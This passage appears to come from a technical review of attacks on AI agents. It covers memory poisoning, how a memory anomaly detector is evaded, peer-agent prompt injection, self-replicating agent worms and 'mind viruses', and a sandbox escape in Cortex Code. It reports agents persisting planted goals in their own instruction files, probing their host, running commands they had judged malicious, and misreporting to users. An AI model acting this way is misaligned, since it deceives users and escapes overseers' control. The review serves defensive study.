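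The tests covered 16 such scenarios, with one malicious message in each and five runs per scenario. The targets were five memory agents, each run on four models in turn: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Each agent began with memories of a simulated five-day working week. The agents saved the payload in about 98% of runs. Once retrieved, it altered their behaviour in about 60% of cases on average, so the share of all runs could be somewhat lower. ExpeL, an agent that treats memories as examples of past work rather than as facts, was the hardest to mislead, with rates between 28% and 63%.

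The wording of the messages affected detection more than it affected success. A filter model trained to find prompt injections flagged none of the payloads. A GPT model prompted to look for injections flagged 85% of the messages that gave orders but only 6% of those that made false claims or polite requests.

Torres and colleagues also built a defence that scores each candidate memory rather than searching for known attacks. One model scores the memory on seven points, such as the trustworthiness of its source and whether it could change the agent's behaviour, and a second model checks whether the message has manipulated the first. The strictest version admitted about 15% of the payloads on three of the four models, but with Llama 3.1 8B it admitted 77%. A further check at retrieval brought the overall attack success rate below 12%, or 20% for Llama, and only slightly reduced accuracy on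 ordinary tasks. The attackers in these tests did not know about the defence or adapt to it, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

### An anomaly detector and its limits

Gowda tested three attacks against the same store of 1,000 synthetic entries, such as reminders, calendar events and user preferences. AgentPoison planted 5 entries, MINJA planted 10, and InjecMEM, which needs a single interaction, planted 15. Retrieval success was the share of 100 target queries for which a planted entry ranked in the top five results. It was 100% for AgentPoison with its trigger, 14% for MINJA and 7% for InjecMEM.

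Malicious entries often reached the model without making the attack succeed. In a separate test with 50 queries, GPT-4o-mini had five tools for tasks such as email and reading files. The AgentPoison attack caused a harmful tool call in 48% of the queries. Entries from the MINJA attack entered the model's context five times but caused no harmful calls.

These results also weaken one of Gowda's warnings. If each query independently has a 14% chance of retrieving one of MINJA's entries, an agent that answers five queries per session has a 1 − 0.86²⁰ ≈ 95% chance of retrieving one within four sessions. Gowda's paper calls this compromise, but 95% is only the chance that the agent is exposed to an entry, not the chance that the entry changes its behavior.

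MEMSAD, the detector that Gowda proposes, checks each entry before the memory saves it. A payload has to lie close to the questions it targets, and the detector treats unusual closeness as a warning sign. Let H be a list of recent queries and E(c) the embedding of a candidate entry c. The score averages the entry's highest similarity to any recent query with its mean similarity to all of them:

s(c) = ½ max cos(E(c), E(q)) + ½ mean cos(E(c), E(q)), over all q in H

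The detector computes the same score for a sample of harmless entries and takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those scores. It rejects c if s(c) > μ + κσ, where κ is 2 in the main tests. Suppose H contains only the query (1, 0), and the harmless entries' scores have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The threshold is then 0.70, so the detector rejects the planted text, which scores 0.96. It would also reject the genuine passage, which scores 0.80, if that passage arrived as a new entry, because a very relevant answer is also unusually close to the question.

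Gowda proves that if an attacker gradually shifts an entry's embedding to lower the highest-similarity half of the score, the entry's similarity to the nearest query also falls. Making the entry less suspicious in this way therefore makes it harder to retrieve. The guarantee for the averaged score is weaker and needs an extra assumption.

In the main test, the detector raised no false alarms, but it caught only 40% of MINJA's entries, 20% of InjecMEM's and none of AgentPoison's. It caught all of AgentPoison's entries when the calibration queries, H, included some with the trigger, but a defender would seldom know the trigger before an attack. In the paper's other tests, the detector caught 80 to 100% of MINJA's entries, and Gowda attributes the difference to the number of planted entries and the calibration. When Gowda used random queries for H instead of queries from the agent's own domain,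 the detector flagged about 95% of harmless entries.

Gowda also describes how an attacker could evade the detector by replacing words with synonyms. Many embedding models give synonyms nearly identical embeddings, so an attacker can replace several words without lowering an entry's rank. In one test, such replacements got 80 to 100% of planted entries past the detector. The similarity of the embeddings does not fully explain this result, because by Gowda's own bound the replacements change the detection score by at most about 0.02, which is enough to hide only entries that were barely above the threshold. In another test in the same paper, the detector still caught 80% of MINJA's entries after synonym replacement. Synonyms are a plausible weakness, but the paper does not establish how serious it is.

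Gowda recommends combining MEMSAD with two other checks and rejecting any entry that fails at least one of the three. The additional checks are a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern that the operator adds to all legitimate entries, and a comparison with 16 fixed probe questions. Together, the three checks caught every planted entry in the main test, but this result is doubtful for MINJA. Gowda acknowledges that the watermark fails when an agent stores its conversations automatically, and MINJA relies on that kind of storage. Without the watermark, the combination would catch at most 47% of MINJA's entries, because MEMSAD caught 40% in that test and the probe questions caught 7%.

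A malicious entry that escapes detection does more harm when many agents share a store. Gowda simulated 20 agents that sometimes saved what they retrieved, so entries could spread among them much as Morris II, a laboratory worm, spread between email assistants. Five planted entries eventually reached all 20 agents. MEMSAD at κ = 2 did not slow the spread, although it reduced the number of new copies from 23 to 18. Lowering κ to 1 stopped the spread, but in another test that setting rejected 10% of harmless entries.

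### From a thousand entries to a live store

Most of the memory experiments use no more than a few thousand entries, and much of the text is synthetic. Gowda's results show that an attack's success can depend strongly on what the store contains. In a second store of 82 real Wikipedia passages, padded with synthetic text to 1,000 entries, MINJA's retrieval success rose from 14% to 58%. AgentPoison stayed at 100%, and InjecMEM fell to zero because its templates did not match factual questions.

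Gowda concludes that a store devoted to one topic is more vulnerable. That may be true, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. More than 900 entries in the supposedly uniform store were filler, and the test questions changed along with the store. An equally good explanation is that few entries could answer the new questions, so MINJA's texts had little competition.

The effect of store size is also unclear. MINJA's retrieval success was between 60 and 70% in stores of 50 to 500 entries but fell to 14% at 1,000. Gradual dilution would not normally produce such a sudden fall. The figure for 1,000 comes from the main evaluation, so a difference in set-up may explain part of it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, MemPoison's retrieval success stayed above 95% as the store grew from 1,000 to 7,000 entries.

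A planted entry competes only with entries that are close to the same question. If one genuine entry in 1,000 would outrank it, a store of 1,000 entries contains one such competitor on average, and the planted entry will almost certainly reach the top five. A store of a million entries with the same mix of topics contains about 1,000 competitors, and the planted entry has practically no chance of reaching the top five. Additional entries on other subjects do not reduce its chances. A company may have millions of documents but only two or three emails that mention a certain supplier's bank details, so a planted email about those details would have few competitors.

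In PoisonedRAG, texts written for a particular question ranked in the top five among 8.8 million passages, so a database's size alone does not protect it. However, this result does not apply directly to agents' memories, because those systems may rewrite, merge or delete entries. Live databases may also combine embeddings with keyword search, and Wang and colleagues expect their triggers to transfer less well to such systems.

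Small experiments can show that a mechanism works and which parts it needs, and they can compare attacks or defences on the same store. They cannot show how often an attack would succeed in a live system, partly because the researchers always ask the question that the planted entry targets. Suppose that one request in 500 concerns the targeted supplier and that the attack works on 60% of those requests, so the chance of success per request is 0.12%. If the entry stays in place for 1,000 independent requests, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9988¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 70%. The frequency of relevant requests and the lifetime of an entry depend on the company, and laboratory experiments do not measure them.

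### Text that leaks out of the store

Vector databases can also reveal text to people who should not have it. An embedding is a list of numbers that preserves much of the information in the original text, and in embedding inversion, an attacker reconstructs the text from those numbers. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to guess the text, embed the guess, compare the result with the target embedding and correct the guess. After repeated corrections, it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Texts of that length are only a sentence or two, and many systems embed much longer chunks, so the figure does not show that an attacker could recover a whole document word for word.

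To reconstruct text from embeddings, which is called inversion, an attacker needs a copy of the embeddings and a way to query the model that produced them. A thief who takes a whole database usually doesn't need inversion, because most databases store the original text next to each embedding. Some operators have left such databases open on the internet. Inversion matters more when a company keeps its documents in-house and sends only the embeddings to an outside service. The company then needs to protect the embeddings as carefully as the documents, and to delete both when it deletes a document.

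A leak can also happen without any attack or malfunction, when a child agent has broader search rights than the user it works for. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of the company's dealings with a supplier. The parent spawns a reader child, which searches with a shared service account. That account can open the legal department's files, although the employee cannot. The child finds a confidential memo that matches the query and quotes it in its report.

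The standard remedy is to apply the user's permissions at retrieval. The database should rank only the entries the user may read and return the top k. If it instead ranks all entries and then removes the forbidden ones, confidential files may fill the top k, and the user may get few or no results even though permitted ones exist. The database has to enforce the rule itself, because an instruction to the child's model to ignore confidential passages would still leave them in its context.

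In an agent network, the check works only if every spawned agent receives the user's identity in a form that no agent's model can alter. A child agent should read an entry only if both the user's permissions and the child's own role allow it. Every chunk needs the access rules of the document it came from, and the database has to update them when someone's rights change. Notes that agents write also need access rules, because if a child summarises a confidential memo and saves the summary without restrictions, another user's agent can retrieve it.

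Permission checks do not prevent poisoning, because the user is often allowed to read the planted text. The false supplier email is in the employee's own mailbox, so a search with the employee's rights will find it. Permission checks also do not stop an agent from sending out data that the user is allowed to see, which was the danger in EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Wang and colleagues point to a further problem with workplace assistants that serve a whole chat channel and build up one memory for all its members. Every member is allowed to read that memory, and any member, or anyone who takes over a member's account, can influence what it contains.

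## Experiments on spread from agent to agent

A planted database entry first reaches the agent that retrieves it. The payload may then cross to another agent, which acts on it. It may also lead each recipient to pass it on, so that it keeps spreading without further work by the attacker. The supplier fraud only requires the payload to reach another agent, because the attacker succeeds as soon as the payments child changes the bank account. A worm, which is a program or text that copies itself from one host to the next, also requires each recipient to pass it on.

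A payload that passes from one agent to another may not spread further. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) put three agents in a group chat and gave one of them a secret. In one run, a prompt injection made that agent reveal the secret to the others, but neither of them repeated it. The researchers used a small model and ran each test only three to five times, so the result is an example of spread stopping after one step but does not show how often this happens.

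### Requests from a peer agent

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models obey another agent more readily than a person or a document. The researchers tried to make 18 models, released between late 2024 and mid-2025, start a program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. In the direct attack, the attacker typed the instruction to an agent with command-line access. In the retrieval attack, the researchers hid the instruction in a document as tiny white text on a white background, and an ordinary user asked a question that led the agent to retrieve the document.

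The peer attack used two agents. A question-answering agent retrieved the poisoned document but had no command line, so it asked a terminal agent to run the command. The terminal agent took its instructions only from the question-answering agent and never interacted with the user.

The direct attack worked on 17 of the 18 models (94.4%), the retrieval attack on 15 (83.3%) and the peer attack on all 18. The researchers tried six versions of the prompt, with up to three runs each, and counted a model as vulnerable if an attack worked at least once, so these figures do not mean that a model obeys every request from a peer. In the paper's detailed results, which cover 108 combinations of model and prompt for each attack, the direct attack worked in about 74% of combinations, the retrieval attack in 58% and the peer attack in 81%.

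Some models' behavior changed much more than the average. Claude 4 Opus ran the program for one of the six prompts when the instruction was in a document, but for five of the six when a peer sent the command. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from none to five. Llama 4 resisted every direct and retrieval attack but complied with four of the six peer requests. In most of the successful retrieval and peer attacks, the user still received a correct answer and had no reason to suspect an attack.

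Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents by default, because safety training covers requests from people and neglects requests from agents. They argue that only trust between agents could explain the difference. However, the wording of the requests also differed. In the direct and retrieval attacks, the command came with a message urging the model to run it immediately without asking. The terminal agent usually received the bare command, so it had fewer signs of an attack. Its system prompt also stated that other agents would call on it to complete operations. The paper reports no test in which a person sent the same bare command, which would have separated the effect of the sender from that of the wording.

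In the direct attack, five models identified the command as malicious for at least some prompts but still ran it. The paper argues that this is partly because models treat access to a tool as permission to use it.

When the researchers gave three of the models a tool that only tested network connections, the direct and retrieval attacks still worked because the models included the attacker's command in the tool's input. The peer attack failed on all three because the terminal agent extracted the network address it needed and dropped the rest. When the researchers switched to a tool whose options could start other programs, the peer attack again worked on all three. Handing a task to an agent with a narrow job can filter out a payload, but only if the agent's tools are as limited as they appear.

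### Injections in a six-agent financial pipeline

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, studied how injections spread between agents in a system closer to one a company might use. An orchestrator divided the analysis of financial filings among five other agents, which retrieved documents, ran code, analysed results, checked compliance and wrote the output. The researchers defined 14 attack vectors (ways to get an injection into the system) and wrote 50 payloads for each. An attack succeeded if the target agent did something outside its permitted role.

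| Where the attack enters | Vectors | Success with warnings in system prompts | Success with four added defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| Coordination by the orchestrator | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |

The attacks through messages started from an agent that was already compromised. It could put instructions in its report to another agent (which worked in 36% of attempts) or imitate the format of system messages (34%). It could also send a report so long that it pushed the recipient's own instructions out of the context (28%), or ask for subtasks from agents outside the plan (26%). These attacks bypass any filter that checks only what enters the system from outside.

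The baseline rates are probably too high for current systems. Paul and Nandy used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported the highest rate among the three for each vector. Taking the highest rate raises the figure even if the models are equally vulnerable. If each had a true rate of 30%, the highest rate from three independent samples of 50 would average about 35%. The highest rates for different vectors may also come from different models, so the combined baseline of 31.2% may not describe any one system.

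The four defences were signed messages with a record of where each came from, filters at every agent's boundary, tool access limited by role, and a monitor for unusual communication. According to the paper, together they reduced the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The rates in the last column of the table average 3.2% when weighted by the number of vectors, and the paper does not explain the difference.

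Signing alone reportedly cut attacks through messages from 31% to 2.8%, because an attacker cannot forge a signature. That argument covers only messages that an outsider inserts between two agents, so the result is hard to credit fully. A compromised agent can sign its own report, and the signature will be valid. In the supplier example, the reader child would sign its false statement about the bank account like any other report. The record of origins could help if the recipient distrusted everything that began with an outside email, but Paul and Nandy do not test the record separately.

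The boundary filters also wrongly flag 2.3% of legitimate content. A typical workflow in the study contains 15 messages between agents, so if the rate applies to each message independently, about 1 − 0.977¹⁵ ≈ 29% of workflows would trigger at least one false alarm. The researchers refined their payloads to get past the warnings in system prompts but did not adapt them to the four defences. They acknowledge that attackers who did so might succeed more often.

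### Early self-copying prompts

Neither of these studies tested whether the recipients would keep passing the payload on. Researchers had demonstrated such spread in 2024 with Morris II, a worm that spread through the stored messages that email assistants retrieved. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, note that in attacks through such stores, the software saves incoming text word for word. It therefore copies the payload even if no model adopts it as its own goal. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, add that Morris II gained no lasting control over an assistant and stopped spreading when the assistant no longer retrieved the poisoned message.

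*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) demonstrated payloads that copy themselves across connected agents. The risks included data theft and fraud. According to Lupinacci and colleagues, more powerful models carried out these attacks more effectively. They also note that the spread relied partly on material in the agents' environment, not only on messages between agents.

### AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues built a worm that gets each victim to write the payload into the standing instructions that OpenClaw loads at the start of each session. Their paper first appeared in March 2026, when they called the worm ClawWorm. An attack has three phases, and the researchers counted it as successful only if it completed all of them:

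- persistence: the victim saves the payload in its standing instructions;
- execution: the victim carries out the attacker's task after a restart;
- propagation: when the victim answers an ordinary message in a new channel, its reply includes the payload.

An infected agent could pass the payload to a victim by one of three routes, which were sharing a link to a web page, recommending a skill (an add-on package for agents) from a public marketplace, or sending the payload directly in a message. The attacker's task was to collect information about the computer, waste its resources, or fetch further instructions from a server. The researchers ran every combination of route and task 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. They infected the first agent themselves, and it then had up to three attempts to infect the victim, each with up to eight turns of conversation.

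| Model | Persistence | Execution | Propagation | All three phases | All three at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% | 22% |

The average attack success rate is 63%. The 64.5% reported for the worm's first release is the average of four models and excludes Nemotron-3-Super, which lowers the average slightly.

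Repeated attempts raised the rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78% and nearly doubled it for Kimi-K2.5. Qiao and colleagues found a similar effect in a test where a root agent delegated requests to an agent with a secret key. A single request for the key failed in all five runs, but repeating it up to 15 times succeeded in three of five.

The success rate also varied by route. Spread succeeded in 82% of trials through skills, 55% through direct messages and 51% through web pages. The researchers' scripted setup included pre-installed skill packages, so the 82% may not account for whether an agent would choose to install one.

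In Zhang and colleagues' results, the success rate depended on the payload's task, although they claim it did not. Averaged over routes and models, the rates were 69% for collecting information, 62% for wasting resources and 57% for taking instructions from a server. With GLM-5 and a direct message, the rate was 62% for collecting information and 16% for taking instructions from a server.

The researchers let infected agents pass the worm on for up to five hops. The average chain was 4.8 hops for skills, 4.1 for web pages and 3.0 for direct messages. A skill or web page delivers the same file every time, whereas a model may reword a direct message before passing it on. The wording weakened along the chain, for example from a coordinator's order to a peer's suggestion. These chains apparently ran on the default model, Minimax-M2.5, which was the easiest to infect, so these lengths are possible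 but may not be typical.

An adapted version of the worm also worked on Hermes. In 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5, it completed all three phases 57% of the time, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw. Hermes's design hindered the worm because it scans new skills for dangerous patterns and loads their full text only when an agent needs it. The scanner blocked the original payloads every time but missed the adapted ones.

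An agent can pass on the worm without carrying out the attacker's task. When Zhang and colleagues blocked commands on OpenClaw, execution fell to zero, but 75% of victims still saved the payload and 70% still passed it on. Confining all tools to a sandbox, where changes to the standing instructions disappear at the end of the session, stopped all three phases (saving, execution and spread). None of the 82 readable OpenClaw configurations that the researchers found on GitHub used this sandbox, although published files may not be representative.

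### Mind viruses in a coding team and a chain

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied payloads that spread through conversation. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on to others. They had a model write candidate payloads, tested how well each one spread, and had the model revise the most successful ones over several rounds.

In the first experiment, six agents worked on a software project for 30 turns each. One agent began with the mind virus in its system prompt and could only send messages. Each virus promoted whale welfare, AI welfare, one country's dominance or AI dominance over people. Each agent had a file for notes that it would need after its context was wiped. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its final notes clearly advocated the idea, so a polite reply to the infected agent was not enough.

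The harmless ideas spread more widely than the harmful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted the harmless ideas but resisted AI supremacy, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were susceptible to AI supremacy. In one run with Gemini 3 Flash, agents abandoned the project, edited files to preserve the new goal and probed the cloud service that hosted them. Agents probed the service in only one of 20 trials, but they tried to make the goal survive a restart more often.

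The spread also depended on which agents could message each other. In the main version of the experiment, the infected agent could message all the others. In another version, it could message only one teammate, which could then message the rest. Few infections got past that teammate, so the original agent, rather than the agents it had infected, caused much of the spread in the main version.

The second experiment, the virus chain, tested onward spread more directly. An infected agent exchanged messages with a clean one, and the software then wiped both agents' contexts. A virus survived only if the newly infected agent had saved it to a file. That agent then exchanged messages with another clean one, and so on for up to ten hops. As in OpenClaw, each agent could edit a file named SOUL.md, which the software loaded into the agent's system prompt.

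Ideas often changed as they passed through the chain. A virus about AI rights, for instance, lost its position on rights but kept the theme of agents who remember one another. The most durable viruses included an instruction to copy part of the text exactly. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare them to quines, programs that output their own source code.

Four other viruses each contained a request for an action. The requests were to create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly alter the software that records code changes, delete a user's files, and run an installation script from an unknown source. All four viruses spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The spread of the file-deleting virus qualifies the finding about harmful payloads, since deleting files is plainly harmful. Its text presented the deletion as tidying up after the machine's previous user, so the models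 may have resisted harm mainly when they recognised it. A virus containing a request for secrets failed completely on Claude Haiku 4.5.

Transmission depended heavily on where the agent saved the virus. The 88% of infected agents that saved it in SOUL.md infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. The other 12% saved it in an ordinary file and infected the next agent in only 17% of meetings. When they failed, it was usually because they did not bring up the virus after the wipe. The overall transmission rate is therefore 0.88 × 55% + 0.12 × 17% ≈ 50%.

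More capable models tended to resist the virus better, with exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the researchers put the virus in its own SOUL.md. It deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a task to do spread the virus less, mostly because they did their work and neglected to pass it on.

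The most effective protection was a paragraph in SOUL.md that warned agents about self-spreading patterns of thought. It reduced infections to almost none, and the researchers failed to evolve new viruses that could overcome it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to delete its virus. The researchers' method for creating viruses was fairly simple, though, and they do not claim that it finds the strongest possible attack.

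Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the present risk real but limited. They argue that an attacker who compromises one agent on a shared machine often does not need to spread further, because that agent already gives access to everything on the machine. The argument is weaker when permissions are divided between agents, as in the supplier example, where the attacker needs to get the payload, or at least its false claim, from the reader child to the payments child.

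### Why the two results differ

The two papers' results are closer than their summaries suggest. AgentWorm succeeded in 55% of direct-message trials, and action viruses spread from one agent to the next in about half of the meetings in the chain. The measures differ because AgentWorm also had to complete the attacker's task, but in both papers a message could often infect a susceptible agent.

AgentWorm's higher average comes largely from skills, which deliver an exact copy of the payload. Papadopoulos and colleagues found a similar advantage when they built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for agents. Viruses that relied on posts failed because agents distrusted the posts, other content diluted the message, and reposts weakened it further. A version that used an installation script to overwrite SOUL.md had moderate success on Gemini 3 Flash. The script did the copying, so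 the virus no longer depended on each agent to repeat it faithfully.

The results also depend on which models were tested. The AgentWorm tests did not include Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most resistant models in the virus chain, and *Mind Viruses* did not test Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant model in the AgentWorm tests. An average over one set of models is therefore weak evidence of how the other set would behave.

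Zhang and colleagues tested three levels of written caution on four models. General advice to be careful lowered the attack success rate from 65% to 55%, and a rule to treat outside content as data lowered it to 53%. The strictest warning prohibited agents from changing their own instruction files in response to requests in messages, web pages or skills, but the worm still succeeded in 37% of trials. The researchers found that where the warnings failed, the models had often read the warning and the payload in the same file, given them equal authority, and followed the payload because its steps were more specific.

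The warning in *Mind Viruses* described self-spreading ideas, and the viruses it was tested against explicitly mentioned copying themselves. AgentWorm disguised its request as routine setup and could try again when a victim refused. These differences might explain the results, but nobody has tested the *Mind Viruses* warning against AgentWorm. A short warning is easy to add and worth including, but the AgentWorm results are a reason not to rely on it alone.

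### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number R, the average number of new infections that one case causes in a population where nobody else is infected yet. In its simplest form, it is a product like the one for payloads that child agents inherit:

R = c × p

where c is the number of other agents that an infected agent contacts and p is the probability that a contact infects one of them. If an agent makes four contacts and p is 0.3, R is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 and the infection grows. Starting from one infected agent, the expected total after ten generations is about 32.

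If p is only 0.05, R is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 and the infection fades. The expected total, including the original case, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R) = 1 / 0.8 = 1.25

The attacker can still infect many agents in this situation, but must introduce the payload repeatedly, because each introduction leads to only 0.25 further infections on average.

An infection can die out even when R is above 1. If an infected agent has four independent contacts, each with a 0.3 probability of infection, it has a 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% chance of infecting nobody. Later generations can die out in the same way. If q is the probability that the infection eventually dies out, then q = (0.7 + 0.3q)⁴, because each contact must either fail or start a branch that dies out. The relevant solution is q ≈ 0.60, so about 60% of introductions die out, while the rest grow until they run out of agents to infect.

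Zhang and colleagues applied this calculation to AgentWorm. They assumed five contacts per interaction cycle, which gives R = 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5 and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. R depends as much on the assumed number of contacts as on the measured rates. It also depends on which rate is used, because an agent can pass on the worm without carrying out the attacker's task. For Kimi-K2.5, using the 55% propagation rate raises R to 2.75. If each contact allows only one attempt at infection, the 22% rate applies and R falls to 1.1.

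The researchers then projected the worm's spread through 40,000 OpenClaw agents. If operators cleaned 5% of infected agents per cycle and cleaned agents could catch the worm again, about 95% of the population would be infected at any time, even with Kimi-K2.5. If operators cleaned half of the infected agents per cycle, the share would still be 37%. These results depend on assumptions about contacts and cleaning, which the experiments did not measure. The researchers acknowledge that other messages, human observers and stricter settings would slow the worm in practice.

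R also determines how many agents need protection. If a fraction v of them cannot catch the infection, the reproduction number falls to R(1 − v). With R = 4.2, v must exceed 1 − 1/4.2 ≈ 76% to bring the reproduction number below 1. For the virus chain, where p is about 0.5, the infection grows only if each infected agent has more than two contacts on average.

### Where uniform mixing fails

These calculations assume uniform mixing, meaning every agent is equally likely to meet every other. Agent networks rarely work that way. Suppose one parent has 99 children, each child communicates only with the parent, and p is 0.3. The 100 agents average 1.98 contacts each, so the simple formula gives R ≈ 0.59 and an expected total of about 2.5 cases per introduction.

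If a child is infected first, there is a 70% chance that the parent is not infected and the spread ends at once. Otherwise, the parent passes the payload to about 29 of the other 98 children, and the infection then stops because the children have no other agents to infect. The expected total is 1 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.3 × 98) ≈ 10 cases, four times as many as the formula predicts. An average number of contacts does not show how often the infection fails to spread or how large the occasional outbreak is.

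A shared database or skill marketplace can play the same role as the parent. But a single agent can also be a bottleneck, like the only teammate that the infected agent could reach in the second version of the coding team.

The value of p also varies between companies. A company may run all its agents on the same model with nearly the same instructions, so a payload that works on one will probably work on most of the others. Suppose that p is 0.9 in a third of companies and 0 in the rest. With four contacts, R is 3.6 in the vulnerable companies and 0 elsewhere, although the average p of 0.3 would give an R of 1.2. Mixing models from different developers could interrupt the spread, but an attacker could still look for payloads that work on several of them.

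Agents also often contact the same colleagues repeatedly. An agent that works with the same four colleagues every day soon has no new ones to infect, which uniform mixing does not account for. But each further conversation gives it another chance to infect a colleague who resisted earlier, and repeated attempts helped AgentWorm considerably. Rewording can lower p at each hop, so a rate from the start of a chain may not apply at its end.

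The population of agents also changes while the payload spreads. A child agent created for a single task may finish before it contacts any agent other than its parent. But an infected parent that copies its whole conversation into its children adds an infected agent each time it spawns one.

The position of a protected agent can matter more than the number of agents protected. In the example with 99 children, making the parent immune stops all spread from an infected child, while making one child immune prevents less than one infection on average. Under uniform mixing, the two choices would have the same effect.

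## Flaws demonstrated in commercial products

In many laboratory experiments, researchers choose the agents, tools and permissions themselves. Other researchers have attacked commercial AI products with the vendor's own filters and access rules in place. One successful attack proves that the whole chain, from planted text to harmful action, can work in a product that customers use. It is much weaker evidence of how often the attack would work, because researchers usually publish a route that succeeded and seldom count failed attempts. It also does not show that any criminal has used the route.

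Many of these researchers work for security companies, and several of those companies sell a remedy for the problem they report. This is a reason for caution about claims that a danger is new or widespread, or that a particular product would stop it. It does not make the demonstrations false, and in each of the main cases below the vendor later changed its product or documentation.

### Cortex Code

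Snowflake, which stores and analyses other companies' data, released a coding agent called Cortex Code on 2 February 2026. Programmers use it from the command line, and it can query their employer's data in Snowflake. In *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware*, the security company PromptArmor describes an attack that it reported to Snowflake three days after the release.

The planted text was at the bottom of the README, or introductory file, of an open-source repository that the user had found online. The user asked Cortex Code for help with the repository, and the main agent spawned a child agent to explore it. The child read the README, and the planted text convinced it that it had to run a certain command. PromptArmor notes that a web search result, a database record or a tool's output could also have carried the text. Many coding agents warn the user before they start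 work in an unfamiliar folder, but Cortex Code did not.

Two barriers should have stopped the command. The first was a check in Cortex Code that compared the parts of each command with a list of safe ones and prompted the user to approve anything else. However, the check skipped some parts, so a dangerous command could pass as safe. The second was a sandbox that restricted access to files and the network. An agent could request to run a command outside the sandbox, subject to the user's approval. Because the faulty check triggered no approval prompt, the command ran outside the sandbox immediately. PromptArmor confirms that the command would have stayed inside the sandbox if the user had turned off the option to leave it.

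The child's command downloaded a program from the attacker's server and ran it on the user's computer with the user's rights. Cortex Code stored login tokens on that computer so that the user did not have to sign in to Snowflake each time. PromptArmor's program found the tokens and used them to copy and then delete every table in the demonstration's Snowflake account. Snowflake lets users limit the role in which the agent queries data, but this did not stop the attack, because the stored tokens gave the program the user's full access.

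The user saw no request for approval, and in one run also received a misleading warning. The first child agent had spawned its own child, which ran the malicious command and reported through its parent to the main agent. By the time the report reached the main agent, it no longer mentioned that the command had already run, so the main agent told the user that it had found a malicious command and advised against running it.

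The misleading warning could do more harm than no warning, because a user who believed it would have no reason to disconnect the computer or cancel the stolen tokens. Facts can be lost in this way when each child agent returns only a final message. For example, if a report preserves a given fact with probability 0.8, the fact survives two reports with probability 0.8² = 0.64. Cortex Code also kept a log of executed commands, which does not depend on these summaries, and PromptArmor could see the request to leave the sandbox there. A framework could show the user such entries directly. PromptArmor observed the misleading warning only once, so the case does not show how often this loss happens.

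Snowflake confirmed the flaw on 12 February and released a fix in version 1.0.25 on 28 February. The two companies announced it together on 16 March. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-6442 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of software flaws. The US government's vulnerability database published its entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-6442* (2026), a month after the announcement. Snowflake's bulletin, *CVE-2026-6442*, confirms that untrusted content such as a malicious repository could make the agent run an attacker's code without the user's consent. The fix takes effect when the user next starts the program.

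The bulletin classifies the flaw as faulty command validation and mentions neither child agents nor the misleading warning. A better command check fixes the flaw that caused the damage here, but it does not stop a child agent from reading a payload in a README or leaving an important fact out of its report.

PromptArmor estimates that the attack worked about half the time but does not report the number of attempts. Five successes in ten attempts would be consistent with a true rate between about 19 and 81%, while 50 in 100 would narrow the range to about 40 to 60%. Snowflake adds that success depends on the model, so the rate may change when a customer switches models.

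Tenable's *CVE-2026-6442* (2026) lists an official severity score of 8.3 out of 10 for the flaw in Cortex Code, on a standard scale called the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The scale rates the difficulty of an attack only as "low" or "high" complexity and does not include the share of attempts that succeed. The record rates this attack as high complexity and notes that the user has to act first, in this case by asking for help with the repository.

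### Now Assist

The attack on Cortex Code was only partly a contextual exploit, because the payload also needed a flaw in the program code. An attack on Now Assist needed no such flaw. Now Assist is a set of AI features, including agents, in ServiceNow's software, which companies use to run help desks and other internal services. Aaron Costello, who then led research at the security company AppOmni, found the attack in 2025, and the company published it that November.

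When a Now Assist agent cannot complete a task alone, a component called the orchestrator looks for a suitable agent on the same team, and another component passes the task on. Costello identified three defaults that make this possible: both language models that customers could choose supported the feature, agents that a customer deployed to the same chat assistant automatically joined the same team, and the orchestrator could find any agent as soon as the customer published it.

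This differs from spawning because the recruited agent already exists, and a reviewer may have examined it before release. But the link between the two agents appears only at runtime, so a reviewer who examined each agent separately would not have seen what they could do together.

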